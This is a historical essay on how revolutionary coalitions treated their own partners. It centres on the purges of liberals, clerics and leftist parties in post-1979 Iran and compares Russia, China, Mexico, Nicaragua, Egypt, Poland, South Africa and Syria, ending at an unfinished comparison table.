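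Local committees, or *komitehs*, had sprung up during the last months of the Shah's rule. Tehran alone soon had 1,500 of them, and they took over policing, made arrests and seized property. Abrahamian compares them to the Russian soviets, except that workers and soldiers elected the soviets, while the clergy appointed the *komitehs*. A rival could therefore hope to win a majority in a soviet, but not in a *komiteh*.

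Khomeini also set up revolutionary courts within days of the victory and chose clerics as judges. The courts tried people in hours or minutes, without defence lawyers and outside the Justice Ministry's appeal system. In one case, the judge Sadeq Khalkhali cut Evin prison's communications with the outside world so that Bazargan, the head of the government, could not plead for the life of Amir-Abbas Hoveida, a former prime minister under the Shah.

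In their first 28 months the courts executed 757 people, 497 of them for political offences. Most of the political victims had served the old regime, and calls for revenge against such people were widespread, so the coalition's other members had less reason to object to the courts at first than they would have later. In 1980 the judges began using a new charge of "counterrevolution" and executed more than fifty people under it, including some Marxists who had supported ethnic minorities. A June 1979 rule had described the courts as temporary, but Nasiri and Faghfouri Azar (2022), in *Investigating the 1981 Massacre in Iran*, trace how they became a permanent part of the justice system as judges extended religious charges from the Shah's officials to political opponents of every kind.

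Khomeini created the Revolutionary Guards in May 1979 to balance both the regular army, which had served the Shah, and the armed left. The Guards began with about 6,000 men and grew into a full military force. In February, his lieutenants had founded the Islamic Republican Party (IRP), led by Ayatollah Mohammad Beheshti. Street gangs called *hezbollahis* attacked the meetings and newspaper offices of the party's opponents.

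These bodies duplicated almost everything a cabinet normally controls. Gilles Kepel, a French scholar of political Islam, writes that Khomeini repeatedly gave an ally office, let him take responsibility for governing, and used the committees and the Guards to undermine his authority. This describes Bazargan's case well. It is harder to say whether Khomeini intended it from the first day, since some committees had formed on their own and he would have needed competent ministers in any case.

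### The constitution and the fall of the liberals

In March 1979 Iranians voted on whether to replace the monarchy with an "Islamic Republic", a term the ballot did not define. The Freedom Movement, the National Front, Shariatmadari's party and the Tudeh all supported it. Keesing's (1984), a digest of world news, reports that the Tudeh called the revolution a "people's revolution of religious tendency." The Fedaian and several Kurdish parties urged a boycott. The government reported that 98.2 percent voted in favour. Each party that supported the change could imagine a different republic, much as the members of a negative coalition can all support "democracy" while meaning different things by it.

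The Kurds were among the first partners to fight the new state. Revolts by Kurds, Arabs and Turkmens began in the spring of 1979, and some took the government more than a year to put down.

In June the government published a draft constitution that had no ruling jurist, and Khomeini said it was correct. The left found it too conservative and wanted large changes. The planners of the Assembly of Experts, a small elected body, intended it to approve the draft quickly, before leftists could alter it. The historian Shaul Bakhash calculated that the IRP and its allies controlled about 80 percent of the seats. Critics accused the winners of rigging votes and attacking candidates, though the margin was wide even allowing for some fraud. The assembly threw out the draft and wrote a new constitution that shut out the liberals as well as the left. It centered on a Supreme Leader, who would command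 the armed forces and appoint senior officials.

While the assembly worked, a new press law closed several dozen newspapers that opposed clerical rule. The National Democratic Front, a left-leaning group related to the National Front, brought tens of thousands of protesters to the University of Tehran. *Hezbollahis* injured hundreds of them, and the authorities banned the party and ordered its leader's arrest.

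On 4 November students loyal to Khomeini seized the United States embassy and took its staff hostage. The United States had just admitted the Shah for cancer treatment, and both Khomeini and leftist groups were demanding that he return to face trial. Bazargan ordered the students to release the hostages. They ignored him, and he resigned. Abolhassan Banisadr, who soon became president, later recalled Khomeini saying that the seizure had united the people and frightened opponents, and that it would make the constitution easier to pass. Banisadr had become Khomeini's enemy by the time he told this story, but voters did approve the constitution a month after the seizure, on a lower turnout than in the March referendum.

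The students also published embassy papers showing that moderate politicians had met American diplomats, but they did not publish similar evidence about senior clerics. A revolutionary court used the papers to convict Bazargan's deputy, Amir-Abbas Entezam, of spying. Bazargan pleaded that he had assigned Entezam to hold the meetings, and that most of the cabinet shared Entezam's doubts about where the revolution was heading. Entezam spent more than sixteen years in prison. Bazargan was treated mildly compared with other partners and kept a seat in parliament until 1984.

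Shariatmadari opposed the new constitution, and in December 1979 his supporters took over the television station in Tabriz. The Revolutionary Guards recaptured it, and the government combined mediation with a huge demonstration for Khomeini. By January 1980 it had banned their party. Shariatmadari remained a danger to the government because his religious rank did not depend on the state. In 1982, after he came under suspicion of knowing about a plot against Khomeini, he apologised on television for not reporting rumours of it, probably to save his son-in-law. The government then stripped him of the title of ayatollah, which had never happened before, and confined him to his house until he died in 1986.

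### Banisadr and the MEK's revolt

Banisadr won the presidency in January 1980, weeks after the liberals had lost most of their power. He was an Islamic intellectual and an adviser to Khomeini who had recruited many secular people to the cause. The IRP won the parliamentary elections that spring and forced him to accept its choice of prime minister, Mohammad-Ali Rajai, whom he called incompetent. Khomeini backed both the president and the party at first. The two sides fought over appointments for over a year, while Khomeini kept the final say.

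From February 1980, gangs attacked the MEK's bookshops and meetings. The government closed the universities, where the left was strongest, and over the following months it dismissed 20,000 teachers and nearly 8,000 military officers. By early 1981 it had shut the MEK's offices, outlawed its newspapers and issued warrants for its leaders. The MEK went underground and backed Banisadr, around whom opponents of clerical rule had gathered.

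Banisadr was hard to classify under the test used earlier in this report. He had millions of votes but no strong party of his own, and his original authority came partly from Khomeini, so at first his removal looked like an internal purge. His alliance with the MEK gave him an organisation, but it was mostly not his own.

The crisis came in June 1981. On 15 June Khomeini accused the National Front of apostasy, a capital crime, for organising a protest against a bill on Islamic punishments. Banisadr and the Freedom Movement had supported the protest, and both had to apologise publicly. On 20 June, as parliament moved to impeach Banisadr, the MEK led the largest demonstrations yet against the government, in Tehran and other cities. Security forces killed dozens of people. Banisadr later escaped abroad with the MEK's help.

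Nasiri and Faghfouri Azar report that the next day a Tehran court announced the execution of fifteen leftists, including the playwright Saeed Soltanpour. On 28 June a bomb at the IRP's headquarters killed about 70 officials, including Beheshti. Assassins later killed Rajai and Beheshti's successor, Mohammad-Javad Bahonar. The MEK had hoped to set off a mass uprising, but none followed.

The MEK was trying to overthrow the state, and the government had reason to fear it. But the authorities had been closing off its legal activity for more than a year, and many of those they executed had taken no part in the revolt. Abrahamian notes that most of the non-MEK leftists who died in those months belonged to Marxist groups that had opposed the uprising. The attorney general of the revolutionary courts, Hossein Moussavi Tabrizi, said in September that everyone who stood against the Imam and the Islamic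 Republic should die. One court confirmed the execution of five people without knowing their names.

### How many people died

Death tolls differ partly because they cover different periods and partly because some include people killed in gun battles. Abrahamian gives a figure for the first months of repression and describes a list of the dead that the MEK published in 1985. Nasiri and Faghfouri Azar consider Abrahamian's figure inaccurate in detail but plausible in size, and criticise him for not sourcing it clearly. They base their own count on names from graves in Tehran's main cemetery, lists from political organisations and human rights groups, and more than 250 official statements in three government-run newspapers. The Iran Tribunal, an unofficial people's tribunal, has kept another record that extends later into the decade.

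| Period | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to November 1981 | 2,665 | Political prisoners executed | Abrahamian |
| June 1981 to March 1982 | More than 3,400 | Named victims in a database | Nasiri and Faghfouri Azar |
| June 1981 to 1983 | 5,000 to over 10,000 | Range of estimates of dissidents killed | Nasser Mohajer, a historian |
| June 1981 to June 1985 | 12,028 | Executions, deaths in fighting and deaths under torture | MEK list |
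| June 1981 to 1988 | Over 11,000 recorded; another estimate above 20,000 | Executed prisoners | Iran Tribunal |

The count of 3,400 executions is most reliable as a minimum, because the courts wanted the public to know about the executions and had announced over 2,800 of them, in 85 cities. The real total for the period may be much higher, since two demolished mass graves in the Tehran cemetery hold the remains of many more people.

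The larger totals need more care. Abrahamian puts the toll at 5,000 by August 1983 and 12,500 by June 1985, which would mean that most of the deaths came well after the government had broken the revolt. It seems likelier that the two figures rest on different sources. The MEK compiled its list as a roll of martyrs and had political reasons to make it long, but it also left out Tudeh members and others who it thought had not actively fought the regime.

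According to almost all the lists, the MEK suffered most. Of the 7,943 executions that Abrahamian breaks down by organisation, 6,472 were of MEK members or supporters, compared with 350 from the Fedaian and 255 from Peykar, a Marxist offshoot of the MEK. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, citing Abrahamian's 1989 book on the MEK, which discusses the group's list, reports that 9,069 members were killed between June 1981 and 1985, a total that seems to include deaths in battle. More than three quarters of the MEK's executed members whose ages are known were under 26, and over a quarter of those whose schooling is known were still at high school.

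In 1988, long after the 1979 coalition had ended, the government executed thousands more political prisoners, many of whom had been in jail and out of politics since the early 1980s. Rehman (2024), the UN's special rapporteur on human rights in Iran, classes both waves of killing as atrocity crimes.

### The Tudeh's wager

The Tudeh outlasted the other leftist parties by supporting the government that was destroying them. Its leader, Nureddin Kianuri, often praised the Islamic Republic on television as the best defence against American imperialism. Some Iranians called him the "Communist Ayatollah", partly because his grandfather had been a famous cleric. The Fedaian split into a Majority faction, which also came to support the government, and a smaller Minority faction, which opposed it.

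The policy reflected the Tudeh's experience with Mossadegh, to whom the party had been hostile until shortly before his fall. According to MERIP (1980), an American research group on the Middle East, the party criticised itself in 1957 for having misunderstood how nationalists could weaken foreign powers. It called for a broad front of all the Shah's opponents. Its leaders had learned that communists could lose everything by standing apart from a popular movement, and in 1979 Khomeini led such a movement.

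The Tudeh Party's leaders also argued about another option. Kianuri's predecessor, Iraj Iskandari, wanted an alliance with the National Front to stop Khomeini's rise. He lost the argument when the National Front's leader submitted to Khomeini, and Kianuri replaced him on the eve of the revolution. After that, the party had hardly any potential partners for a secular alliance, which might have had trouble winning anyway.

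The Soviet official Rostislav Ulianovskii and the Tudeh worked out a long-term strategy. They thought Khomeini's hostility to the United States made him useful for a limited time, and that historical conditions would later favour genuinely socialist forces. In a televised confession in 1983, Kianuri similarly said that the party had looked ahead to a social crisis after Khomeini that might give it more influence, or even power. Interrogators had broken his hand before the broadcast, so the confession is poor evidence on its own, but it fits what is known of the strategy from sources outside the prison.

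A jailed Tudeh member told Time's *Iran* that the Soviets had regarded the clergy as "incorrigible reactionaries" before the revolution. Vladimir Kuzichkin, a KGB officer who worked as a vice-consul in Tehran before defecting to Britain in 1982, wrote that the Soviet government had expected the crackdown and knew that the clergy, like the Bolsheviks, would not tolerate rivals. The Tudeh may have known this too and decided that open opposition would bring the crackdown sooner.

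By 1982 the Tudeh was gaining less from its loyalty. The government had closed the party's newspaper, removed its members from ministries and dropped land reform. In mid-1982 Iran drove the Iraqi army back and decided to invade Iraq, while the Tudeh publicly favoured accepting a UN peace offer. East German state security, in the Wilson Center's *Information about Anti-Communist Activities in Iran* (1983), dated the action against the party's leaders to 6 February 1983. Keesing's reports that in March the IRP's newspaper confirmed the arrests of 30 leading activists. Abrahamian puts the first wave of arrests at about 200 organisers, including 30 central committee members. After the leaders' confessions at the start of May, the government banned the party and arrested about a thousand more members. It soon banned the Majority Fedaian as well.

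One explanation for the timing of the arrests is that Kuzichkin exposed a network of Soviet agents. Declassified UK, a British investigative outlet, has reported on government files about the information he brought and his country's dealings over the Tudeh, and Qantara's *Britain complicit in the crushing of Iran's Tudeh party* summarises the same material. In July 1982 a British diplomat in Tehran judged that Moscow would abandon the Tudeh if it had to. Abrahamian doubts that the defection caused the arrests, because Kuzichkin denied it and said the KGB had orders to keep away from local communists. Abrahamian instead blames the party's growing criticism, especially of the war. Diplomats quoted in the Wilson Center's *Information of the Security Agencies of the VRB* (1983), a Bulgarian report, attributed the arrests to a struggle inside the ruling elite.

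These accounts can all be partly true. Names from a defector would have helped the police decide whom to arrest, and the quarrel over the war would have influenced the timing. Neither explains why the government wanted to get rid of the Tudeh. The Minority Fedaian published what it said was a secret government memo from 1981 with plans to round up all leftists, including those who supported the regime. If the memo was genuine, the government was discussing the Tudeh's fate before Kuzichkin left Tehran and before the party began criticising the invasion of Iraq. However, the Minority Fedaian had an obvious interest in showing that the Tudeh had been foolish.

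Sources disagree even about what Kianuri confessed. Abrahamian says that in his first television appearance Kianuri avoided the subject of espionage and gave a long, self-accusing history lesson, though he admitted sending the Soviet embassy reports on politics. But Papers Past's *Iran expels Soviets*, a press report from that May, cites a *Tehran Times* translation in which he admitted delivering top secret military documents. The summary of the Wilson Center's *More on Espionage Confession from Leaders of the Tudeh Party* (1983), an official Iranian agency text, also mentions espionage. Because of how the interrogators obtained the confession, none of these versions can establish what the party had done.

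### Why partners helped to remove one another

The left and the liberals had each expected the other to be the main problem after the Shah. Many Marxists saw liberals as friends of business and Washington and, remembering the 1953 coup, suspected that any meeting with an American diplomat was the start of another. Leftist prisoners had noticed that Bazargan's business associates built Evin prison. Liberals saw communists as servants of Moscow. Much of the left was glad when the embassy crisis brought down Bazargan's government, even though that government had published a constitution without a ruling cleric.

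Some officials who purged others lacked allies when they were later purged themselves. Sadeq Qotbzadeh had been Khomeini's translator in Paris. As head of state broadcasting, he purged royalists, women and leftists from the staff. He later became foreign minister and fell out with the hard-line clergy. In 1982 a military court tried him on charges of plotting against Khomeini, and he was executed. The leftists he had dismissed had little reason to mourn him. He had no organisation of his own, so his death belongs with the internal purges.

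The Tudeh continued to back Khomeini when he turned on Banisadr and the MEK. Supporting them would have exposed the party to the same arrests, while their defeat removed its strongest competitor for young radicals. Moscow had similar reasons for helping. According to Time, the Soviets offered the government assistance against the MEK's guerrillas, and the clergy invited KGB agents to Iran. These choices made sense for a party thinking about the next few months, but they left the Tudeh facing the clergy with no other large organisation that might have helped it.

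Fear explains some of the cooperation. Banisadr and the Freedom Movement apologised for supporting the National Front when Khomeini was threatening people with death for apostasy. Such apologies don't show that they were eager to remove a partner, but the effect was much the same, since the National Front faced the charge of apostasy without public support from anyone important.

In 1983, other parties showed the Tudeh little sympathy. The MEK said the Tudeh belonged on "Khomeini's dungheap" for having supported and spied for him. The Minority Fedaian said it had warned everyone. The Freedom Movement said the Tudeh had always been treacherous and that readers of the Koran could have predicted its end. Even a cleric who had once supported Banisadr congratulated Khomeini. Abrahamian is struck by how few of them asked whether interrogators had tortured the Tudeh men shown on television, since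 some of these parties had lost thousands of members to the same courts. The MEK was still willing to seek help from the Tudeh's patron, the Soviet Union. The Wilson Center's *Soviet Sources on Iran’s Tudeh Party, 1976-1986* describes a December 1985 letter in which the MEK's leader, Massoud Rajavi, asked Mikhail Gorbachev for a $100 million loan.

### Why the clergy won

The mosques and the bazaar gave Khomeini's followers a presence in almost every neighbourhood, which no other faction could match. They could easily staff committees and bring out voters, and after the war began, mosques also distributed ration cards. The political writer Azar Tabari argued that Khomeini already had overwhelming ideological and organisational dominance when the Shah fell. On this view, his partners were never strong enough to share power with him. The Assembly of Experts election supports her case. But the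 IRP could not stop Banisadr from winning the presidency a few months later, so the party was much less popular than Khomeini.

Khomeini's personal standing seems to have mattered more than the IRP's. The National Front's leader submitted to him before the Shah had left. Ayatollah Mahmoud Taleqani, a cleric whom the left admired, warned in April 1979 against a return to despotism. Guards arrested two of his sons, and thousands marched in his support. Khomeini summoned him, rebuked him, and told the press that Taleqani was sorry. Banisadr owed much of his rise to his closeness to Khomeini, and became vulnerable once Khomeini sided with the IRP. The scholar Asghar Schirazi calls the moderate Islamists "credulous and submissive" towards Khomeini. He also thinks that the moderates lacked organisation and ambition, while the radicals misjudged how conservative most Iranians were and refused to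 work with moderates.

Control of force decided who survived an open fight. In early 1979 the army was in disarray and the guerrillas had weapons. The Guards and committees filled that gap within about two years. In the summer of 1981 the MEK could still kill senior officials, but it could not hold a city or protect its supporters from arrest. Khomeini's popularity helped him recruit the men who fought the MEK and the Kurdish parties, but it would probably not have been enough by itself, since these groups had fighters who were prepared to defy him.

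The war with Iraq cannot explain the first removals. Iraq invaded in September 1980, when Bazargan was already out of office and Shariatmadari's party was already illegal. The war did enlarge the Guards, give the committees new reasons to search cars and impose curfews, and make opposition look like treason. It may have made the killing of 1981 easier to carry out, but the MEK's revolt was the immediate trigger. The Tudeh, oddly, got into trouble partly over a war that Iran was by then winning. Ministers who felt close to defeat might have been slower to turn on a loyal ally, though in 1983 the Tudeh could offer them very little on the battlefield.

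The order of events best supports the explanation that the rivals were divided. If the liberals, the left, Shariatmadari's followers and the Kurds had resisted the new constitution together in 1979, the clergy would have faced crowds in Tehran and Tabriz and armed opponents in several regions, with a Guard force only months old. By 1983 the government could arrest the Tudeh's leaders without much risk. Papers Past's *The Ayatollah calls party move a victory*, another report from that May, describes the party as the last potential opposition still operating legally, which overlooks Bazargan but is otherwise fair.

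It remains unclear whether Khomeini's circle had decided on this outcome in advance. The warning in prison and the alleged memo of 1981 suggest that some clergy never meant to live with the left. But Khomeini also approved a constitution in June 1979 that would have given him no formal office, and dropped it only when an assembly full of his followers offered something better. Many of the people around him believed that another coup like the one in 1953 was coming. Ali Khamenei, later Supreme Leader, said that they were "not liberals like Mossadeq and Allende", whom the CIA could easily remove. People who expect a coup may destroy a partner they would rather keep, because they cannot tell whether it will side with the plotters.

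## Other revolutions, including coalitions that did not end in a purge

Writers who argue that revolutionary coalitions turn on their own members usually cite Russia and Iran. Both cases are good evidence of how purges happen, but not of how often, because people choose them as examples for having ended in purges.

The political scientist Geddes (1990) demonstrated the problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* with an example from economics. Scholars had noticed that the governments of five fast-growing countries, including South Korea and Brazil, kept tight control over workers, and many concluded that this control helped the economy grow. But slow-growing countries might have controlled their workers just as tightly, so Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how severely they restricted unions and strikes, and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to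 1982. Across the full set, repression accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in growth, and more repressive countries tended to grow slightly more slowly.

Studying only revolutions that ended in a purge can lead to the same mistake. The Bolsheviks and Khomeini's followers both had a leader with great personal authority, command of armed men outside the old army, and rivals who distrusted one another. Coalitions that stayed at peace may have had these traits too, so two purges cannot show whether purges are more frequent when a trait is present than when it is absent.

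Choosing cases by a trait related to the outcome can also bias the results. Repression seemed to go with growth when Geddes looked only at East Asia, but economies there grew unusually fast, so picking countries by region amounted to picking them by growth. Choosing famous cases probably has the same effect in the study of revolutions, since people remember the bloody ones best. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, take some of their examples of selection bias from research on revolution. Colin Beck, who examined every comparative case study of revolution published from 1970 to 2009, says the choice of cases is a regular subject of dispute in such work.

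One partial remedy is to choose cases with different outcomes. The seven below range from a massacre of allies to a split through elections. Such a set can help show whether a trait is associated with purges, but it can't show how often coalitions purge their partners, because the proportion of purges in it depends on who chose the cases.

### China and Mexico

China in 1927 is the bloodiest of the seven. The Nationalist Party and the much smaller Communist Party were fighting together to reunify a country divided among regional warlords. Communists had joined the Nationalist Party as individuals, under a Moscow-sponsored arrangement. In May 1926 the Nationalists barred them from heading party departments and limited them to a third of the seats on senior committees. The alliance therefore had a written power-sharing rule that favoured the stronger partner.

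That July, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist army began marching north. By the following March it was close to Shanghai, where the Communist-led General Labour Union was preparing to drive out the warlord garrison before the army arrived. According to Smith, in *The Third Armed Uprising and the Shanghai Massacre*, the Communists' "shock brigade" had 1,200 volunteers but only 250 pistols and 200 hand grenades. The rising began on 21 March and succeeded by the next evening. The militias captured many more weapons during the fighting, but at least 200 insurgents died. The militias sent messengers three times to beg the nearest Nationalist general, Bai Chongxi, to come at once. He delayed until one of his commanders refused to wait longer.

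The allies then quarrelled over whether the workers' militias could keep their guns. Moscow had ordered the Communists to avoid a split, so they did not criticise Chiang in public. Chiang meanwhile arranged for the Green Gang, a powerful criminal society, to raise a force against them. On the night of 11 April a gang leader invited the union's president to dinner and had him buried alive. About 500 gang members wearing armbands marked "labour" then picked fights with the militias, and Bai's soldiers stepped in, claiming to be stopping a quarrel among workers. The soldiers had crushed the militias by morning. The next day troops fired on a protest march and killed more than 100 people.

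Smith cites an estimate that up to 2,000 Communists and worker militants died between 12 April and the end of the year. The killing spread far beyond Shanghai, and in July the Nationalists' left wing, which had its own government in Wuhan, expelled the Communists too. According to Sinica Podcast's *This Week in China's History*, the historian Rebecca Karl writes that only 10,000 of the party's 60,000 members survived 1927. The other 50,000 probably include people who quit or lost touch with the party as well as the dead.

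Chiang attacked his allies while their shared enemy still held the north, and his army did not take Beijing until June 1928. When he attacked, he already had other backers, including Shanghai businessmen and the foreign authorities who let the gang members pass through their districts. He also had reason to fear the government in Wuhan, which had been trying to bring him under its control. Smith thinks writers who blame the Communists' defeat on bad leadership greatly underrate how much stronger the other side was.

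Mexico's revolutionaries were more evenly matched. Three main forces fought General Victoriano Huerta, who had seized the presidency in 1913. Venustiano Carranza led the Constitutionalists, who wanted to restore lawful government. Pancho Villa commanded a northern army that was formally part of Carranza's forces, and Emiliano Zapata led about 25,000 southern peasants who were fighting for land. Huerta resigned in July 1914. In August the Federal Army agreed by treaty to surrender and dissolve, leaving the revolutionaries with the only organised armies in the country.

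The victors had made some plans in case they quarrelled. In July, generals from Villa's and Carranza's camps had agreed in the Pact of Torreón to call for a constitutional convention and to keep military commanders out of the presidency. Avila's *Las corrientes revolucionarias y la soberana convencion* divides the convention that followed into four stages. Only Constitutionalists attended the first, in Mexico City. The second, which opened in Aguascalientes on 10 October, brought together delegates from all three factions. It declared itself sovereign and elected a president, Eulalio Gutiérrez, whom Carranza refused to recognise.

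The convention had no troops except those of the factions that agreed with it. In Avila's view, its third stage, from November 1914 to June 1915, was the most productive politically, since the delegates kept working out reforms while their armies fought each other. In April 1915 Carranza's best general, Álvaro Obregón, broke Villa's army at Celaya. Zapata held out in the south until 1919, when a government officer pretended to defect and lured him into an ambush. A year later Obregón turned on Carranza, whose enemies killed him as he fled, and the new government made peace with Zapata's remaining followers.

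Mexico's losing factions suffered at least as much as many victims of a purge, but they were able to fight back for months or years. Carranza's side drafted the 1917 constitution alone but included land reform, one of the losing factions' demands, partly to win over the peasants who had followed Zapata.

### Nicaragua

In Nicaragua one faction had nearly all the guns when the revolution won, but it killed few of its partners. The Sandinista National Liberation Front, a Marxist-led guerrilla movement, overthrew the dictator Anastasio Somoza in July 1979. Business leaders, much of the church and the newspaper *La Prensa* had also opposed him. Somoza's National Guard, which had served as both army and police, collapsed within days after he fled, and the guerrillas became the core of a new army.

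Before the victory, the allies had agreed on a five-member junta and a Council of State with 33 seats, most of them reserved for named organisations. The junta included Violeta Chamorro, whose husband had edited *La Prensa* until gunmen murdered him in 1978, and Alfonso Robelo, a businessman. The Sandinistas first postponed the council, then in April 1980 enlarged it to 47 seats and gave most of the new seats to organisations they controlled. Chamorro and Robelo resigned within days of each other. The Sandinistas replaced them with other moderates, who had even less power.

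Over the next few years the government censored *La Prensa*, and crowds of Sandinista supporters broke up opposition rallies. In November 1980 security agents shot dead Jorge Salazar, a business leader whom they accused of plotting a revolt. Robelo went into exile and joined an armed opposition group, as did Edén Pastora, formerly one of the Sandinistas' most famous commanders. From 1981 the United States financed the contras, a rebel force whose early officers included many of Somoza's guardsmen. The war killed tens of thousands of people.

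In February 1990 Chamorro, one of the excluded partners, ran for president against the Sandinista leader, Daniel Ortega, and won by about 55 percent to 41. The Sandinistas gave up the government, though Ortega's brother Humberto stayed on as head of the army. Most observers would probably have counted Nicaragua as a purge four years earlier, when the government had shut *La Prensa* completely.

It is hard to say why the Sandinistas were milder than the Bolsheviks. The Sandinistas' civilian partners had no militia in 1980, so removing them took little violence. The Sandinistas also needed foreign aid and the businesses that the moderates ran. By the late 1980s the war had exhausted the country, and a regional peace plan committed them to a fair election, which they expected to win.

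### Egypt

Nobody in Egypt's revolutionary coalition ever controlled armed forces. President Hosni Mubarak resigned in February 2011 after eighteen days of protest, and a council of generals took over. The protesters were a clear example of a negative coalition. According to The Cairo Review's *Egypt’s Leaderless Revolution*, secular and Islamist revolutionaries agreed on removing Mubarak but had different hopes for the country and often followed conflicting strategies. They had not agreed on how to divide power.

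Clarke (2023), in *Revolutionary Violence and Counterrevolution*, gives Egypt as an example of a revolution that left the old regime's armed forces mostly or entirely intact. In such cases the revolutionaries can influence the army only by threatening new mass protests, though that threat can be powerful. After about 100 interviews with Egyptian politicians and activists, Clarke (2025), in *Political Elites and Egypt’s Counterrevolution*, argued that they began with considerable leverage over the generals and squandered it.

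The Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement with decades of organising experience, did best in the elections. Its candidate, Mohamed Morsi, won the presidency in June 2012 with about 51 percent of the vote. According to Common Dreams' *What Led to Morsi's Fall and What Comes Next* (2013), the crowd in Tahrir Square celebrated his defeat of Ahmed Shafik, a retired general, as a victory over the old regime. That goodwill faded after Morsi barred the courts from reviewing his decrees in November and his allies pushed through a constitution after most secular delegates had walked out of the drafting.

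By 30 June 2013 huge crowds were demanding that Morsi go. MERIP's *Egypt in Year Three* (2013) describes the movement as exceptionally broad, with supporters of the old regime marching beside people who had helped to overthrow it. It adds that the movement had not set out to bring in the army, though some activists knew this might happen. *Popular Mobilization and Egypt's Counterrevolution* (Clarke 2025) uses protest data to show how the old regime's supporters turned general discontent into a popular movement of their own. On 3 July the army removed Morsi. Five days later soldiers fired on his supporters and killed more than 50, and in August the security forces killed hundreds more while clearing protest camps in Cairo. The government banned the Brotherhood and jailed its leaders.

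Because the army was not a revolutionary partner, this was closer to a counterrevolution, an attempt to restore a version of the overthrown regime, than to a purge of partners in the strict sense. But one wing of the coalition helped the army destroy the other. The generals had governed badly in 2011 and may have had little wish to govern again until secular politicians asked them for help against Morsi.

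Those politicians gained very little. The Carnegie Endowment (2014), a research institute, found that by January 2014 the coalition behind the coup was fragmenting and the old state's institutions had survived. The authorities had begun jailing well-known secular activists, and that spring a court banned the April 6 Youth Movement, which had helped organise the protests against Mubarak. As in Iran, people who had welcomed the removal of a rival were then targeted themselves, with fewer allies left to defend them.

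### Poland and South Africa

Solidarity, the trade union that became Poland's main opposition movement, had no army. In the Round Table talks of early 1989, it and the Communist government agreed that the opposition could compete for 35 percent of the seats in the lower house of parliament and every seat in a new Senate. In June Solidarity won all but one of the seats open to it. Tadeusz Mazowiecki, one of its advisers, became prime minister in August, but the Communists kept the presidency and the ministries that ran the army and the police.

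The Round Table rules divided power between Solidarity and the Communists but did not settle how Solidarity's own leaders should share it. Lech Wałęsa, who had led the union since 1980, held no government office, and in 1990 he began to accuse the prime minister, Mazowiecki, of moving too slowly against the old regime. Poles called the quarrel "the war at the top", and the two men settled it in that year's presidential election. Mazowiecki came third, behind a little-known businessman from Canada, and resigned. Wałęsa won the run-off easily.

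Mazowiecki's supporters founded a party, which finished first in the 1991 parliamentary election with only about 12 percent of the vote. The split fits the idea that allies quarrel once they lose their common enemy, because the Communist party had dissolved itself in January 1990. But Mazowiecki suffered an ordinary electoral defeat rather than a purge, and nobody went to prison over the split.

South Africa's settlement took longer, and far more people died in the process. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against white rule, and released Nelson Mandela from prison. The ANC's closest partners were the South African Communist Party and a large trade union federation. Both the ANC and the government had reason to bargain, because the ANC's guerrillas could not defeat the army and the government could not end the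 unrest in the black townships.

South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 gave any party with at least 5 percent of the seats in parliament a proportional share of cabinet posts, and let a party with 20 percent also name a deputy president. Joe Slovo, a leading Communist, had proposed that the ANC accept power-sharing for a limited period and protect the jobs of white civil servants, which made the deal easier for the old regime to accept. In April 1994 the ANC won almost 63 percent of the vote. Mandela's cabinet included de Klerk's National Party and the Inkatha Freedom Party, a mainly Zulu party that had been the ANC's bitter rival. The old army absorbed the guerrillas.

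The National Party left the cabinet in 1996, after parliament had agreed on a permanent constitution, and became an ordinary opposition party. The Communists and the unions remained the ANC's allies, and Communists held senior posts in its government. The Pan Africanist Congress, which had also fought white rule, failed because it had few voters. It won just over 1 percent of the vote in 1994 and never recovered.

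About 14,000 people died in political violence in South Africa between 1990 and 1994, many of them in fighting between supporters of the ANC and Inkatha. Members of the security forces had secretly armed and trained Inkatha fighters. Although the transition was violent, South Africa is a fairly good example of a winning coalition that did not destroy its members.

### Syria since December 2024

Rebels captured Damascus on 8 December 2024, and Bashar al-Assad fled. The strongest rebel faction was Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group with roots in al-Qaeda, led by Ahmad al-Sharaa. It had defeated several rival rebel groups in north-western Syria years earlier, so part of the struggle between partners took place before the victory. In January 2025 rebel commanders named Sharaa president and announced that their factions, including HTS, would dissolve into a new army. Several leaders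 of the other factions received commands in it.

The largest force outside this arrangement was the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led alliance that controlled the north-east. It was only loosely a partner, because it had spent most of the war fighting the Islamic State with American help and had often avoided fighting Assad. In March 2025 it agreed to merge its institutions with the state, but according to Shafaq News' *Syria* (2026), the two sides could not agree on how SDF fighters would join the army or how much local control would remain.

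China Daily's *Syrian interim leader signs agreement with SDF to integrate institutions* (2026) reports that clashes between the Syrian government and the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF) grew for weeks before a ceasefire on 18 January 2026. The terms, reprinted in The Syrian Observer's *Sharaa and Abdi Seal Ceasefire Deal to Integrate SDF*, gave the government two provinces immediately, along with the border crossings and the oil and gas fields. SDF members would join the ministries individually after security checks, and the government promised not to act against SDF fighters and employees in the two provinces. Shafaq News described the deal as preserving the autonomy of Kurdish-majority areas, but the published terms only safeguarded their "particularity".

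The vaguer wording mattered. The SDF announced its dissolution on 25 August 2026, and two days later Sharaa made its commander, Mazloum Abdi, a presidential adviser. The newsletter writer akmckeever (2026), in *This Week in Northern Syria [33.2026]* quotes an analyst who found that the merger was mainly on the government's terms. Schools in Kurdish areas are allowed to teach Kurdish as a subject, but the Kurds have no political autonomy.

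By late November a new parliament was sitting. Electoral bodies choose two-thirds of its 210 members and the president appoints the rest. News' *Syrian president appoints former SDF leader to parliament* (2026) reports that on 26 November Sharaa gave a vacant seat to Ilham Ahmad, a senior figure from the SDF's side. akmckeever (2026), in *This Week in Northern Syria [46.2026]* later counted 206 members, 13 of them Kurdish, and Ahmad is the only one linked to the main party behind the SDF. Suwayda, a mostly Druze province where hundreds of people died in fighting in July 2025, still has no elected members because the authorities could not hold a vote there.

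Sharaa has so far absorbed rival forces more than he has purged them. But he can dismiss the people he has brought in, and they have given up the armed organisation that made him bargain with them. It is too early to tell whether they can oppose him and keep their freedom.

### The cases side by side

The date of victory is clear in some cases and debatable in others. The table uses October 1917 for Russia and the capture of Shanghai for China.

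| Case | Control of force on the day of victory | Rule for sharing power beforehand | Old regime | War afterwards | What happened to the partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
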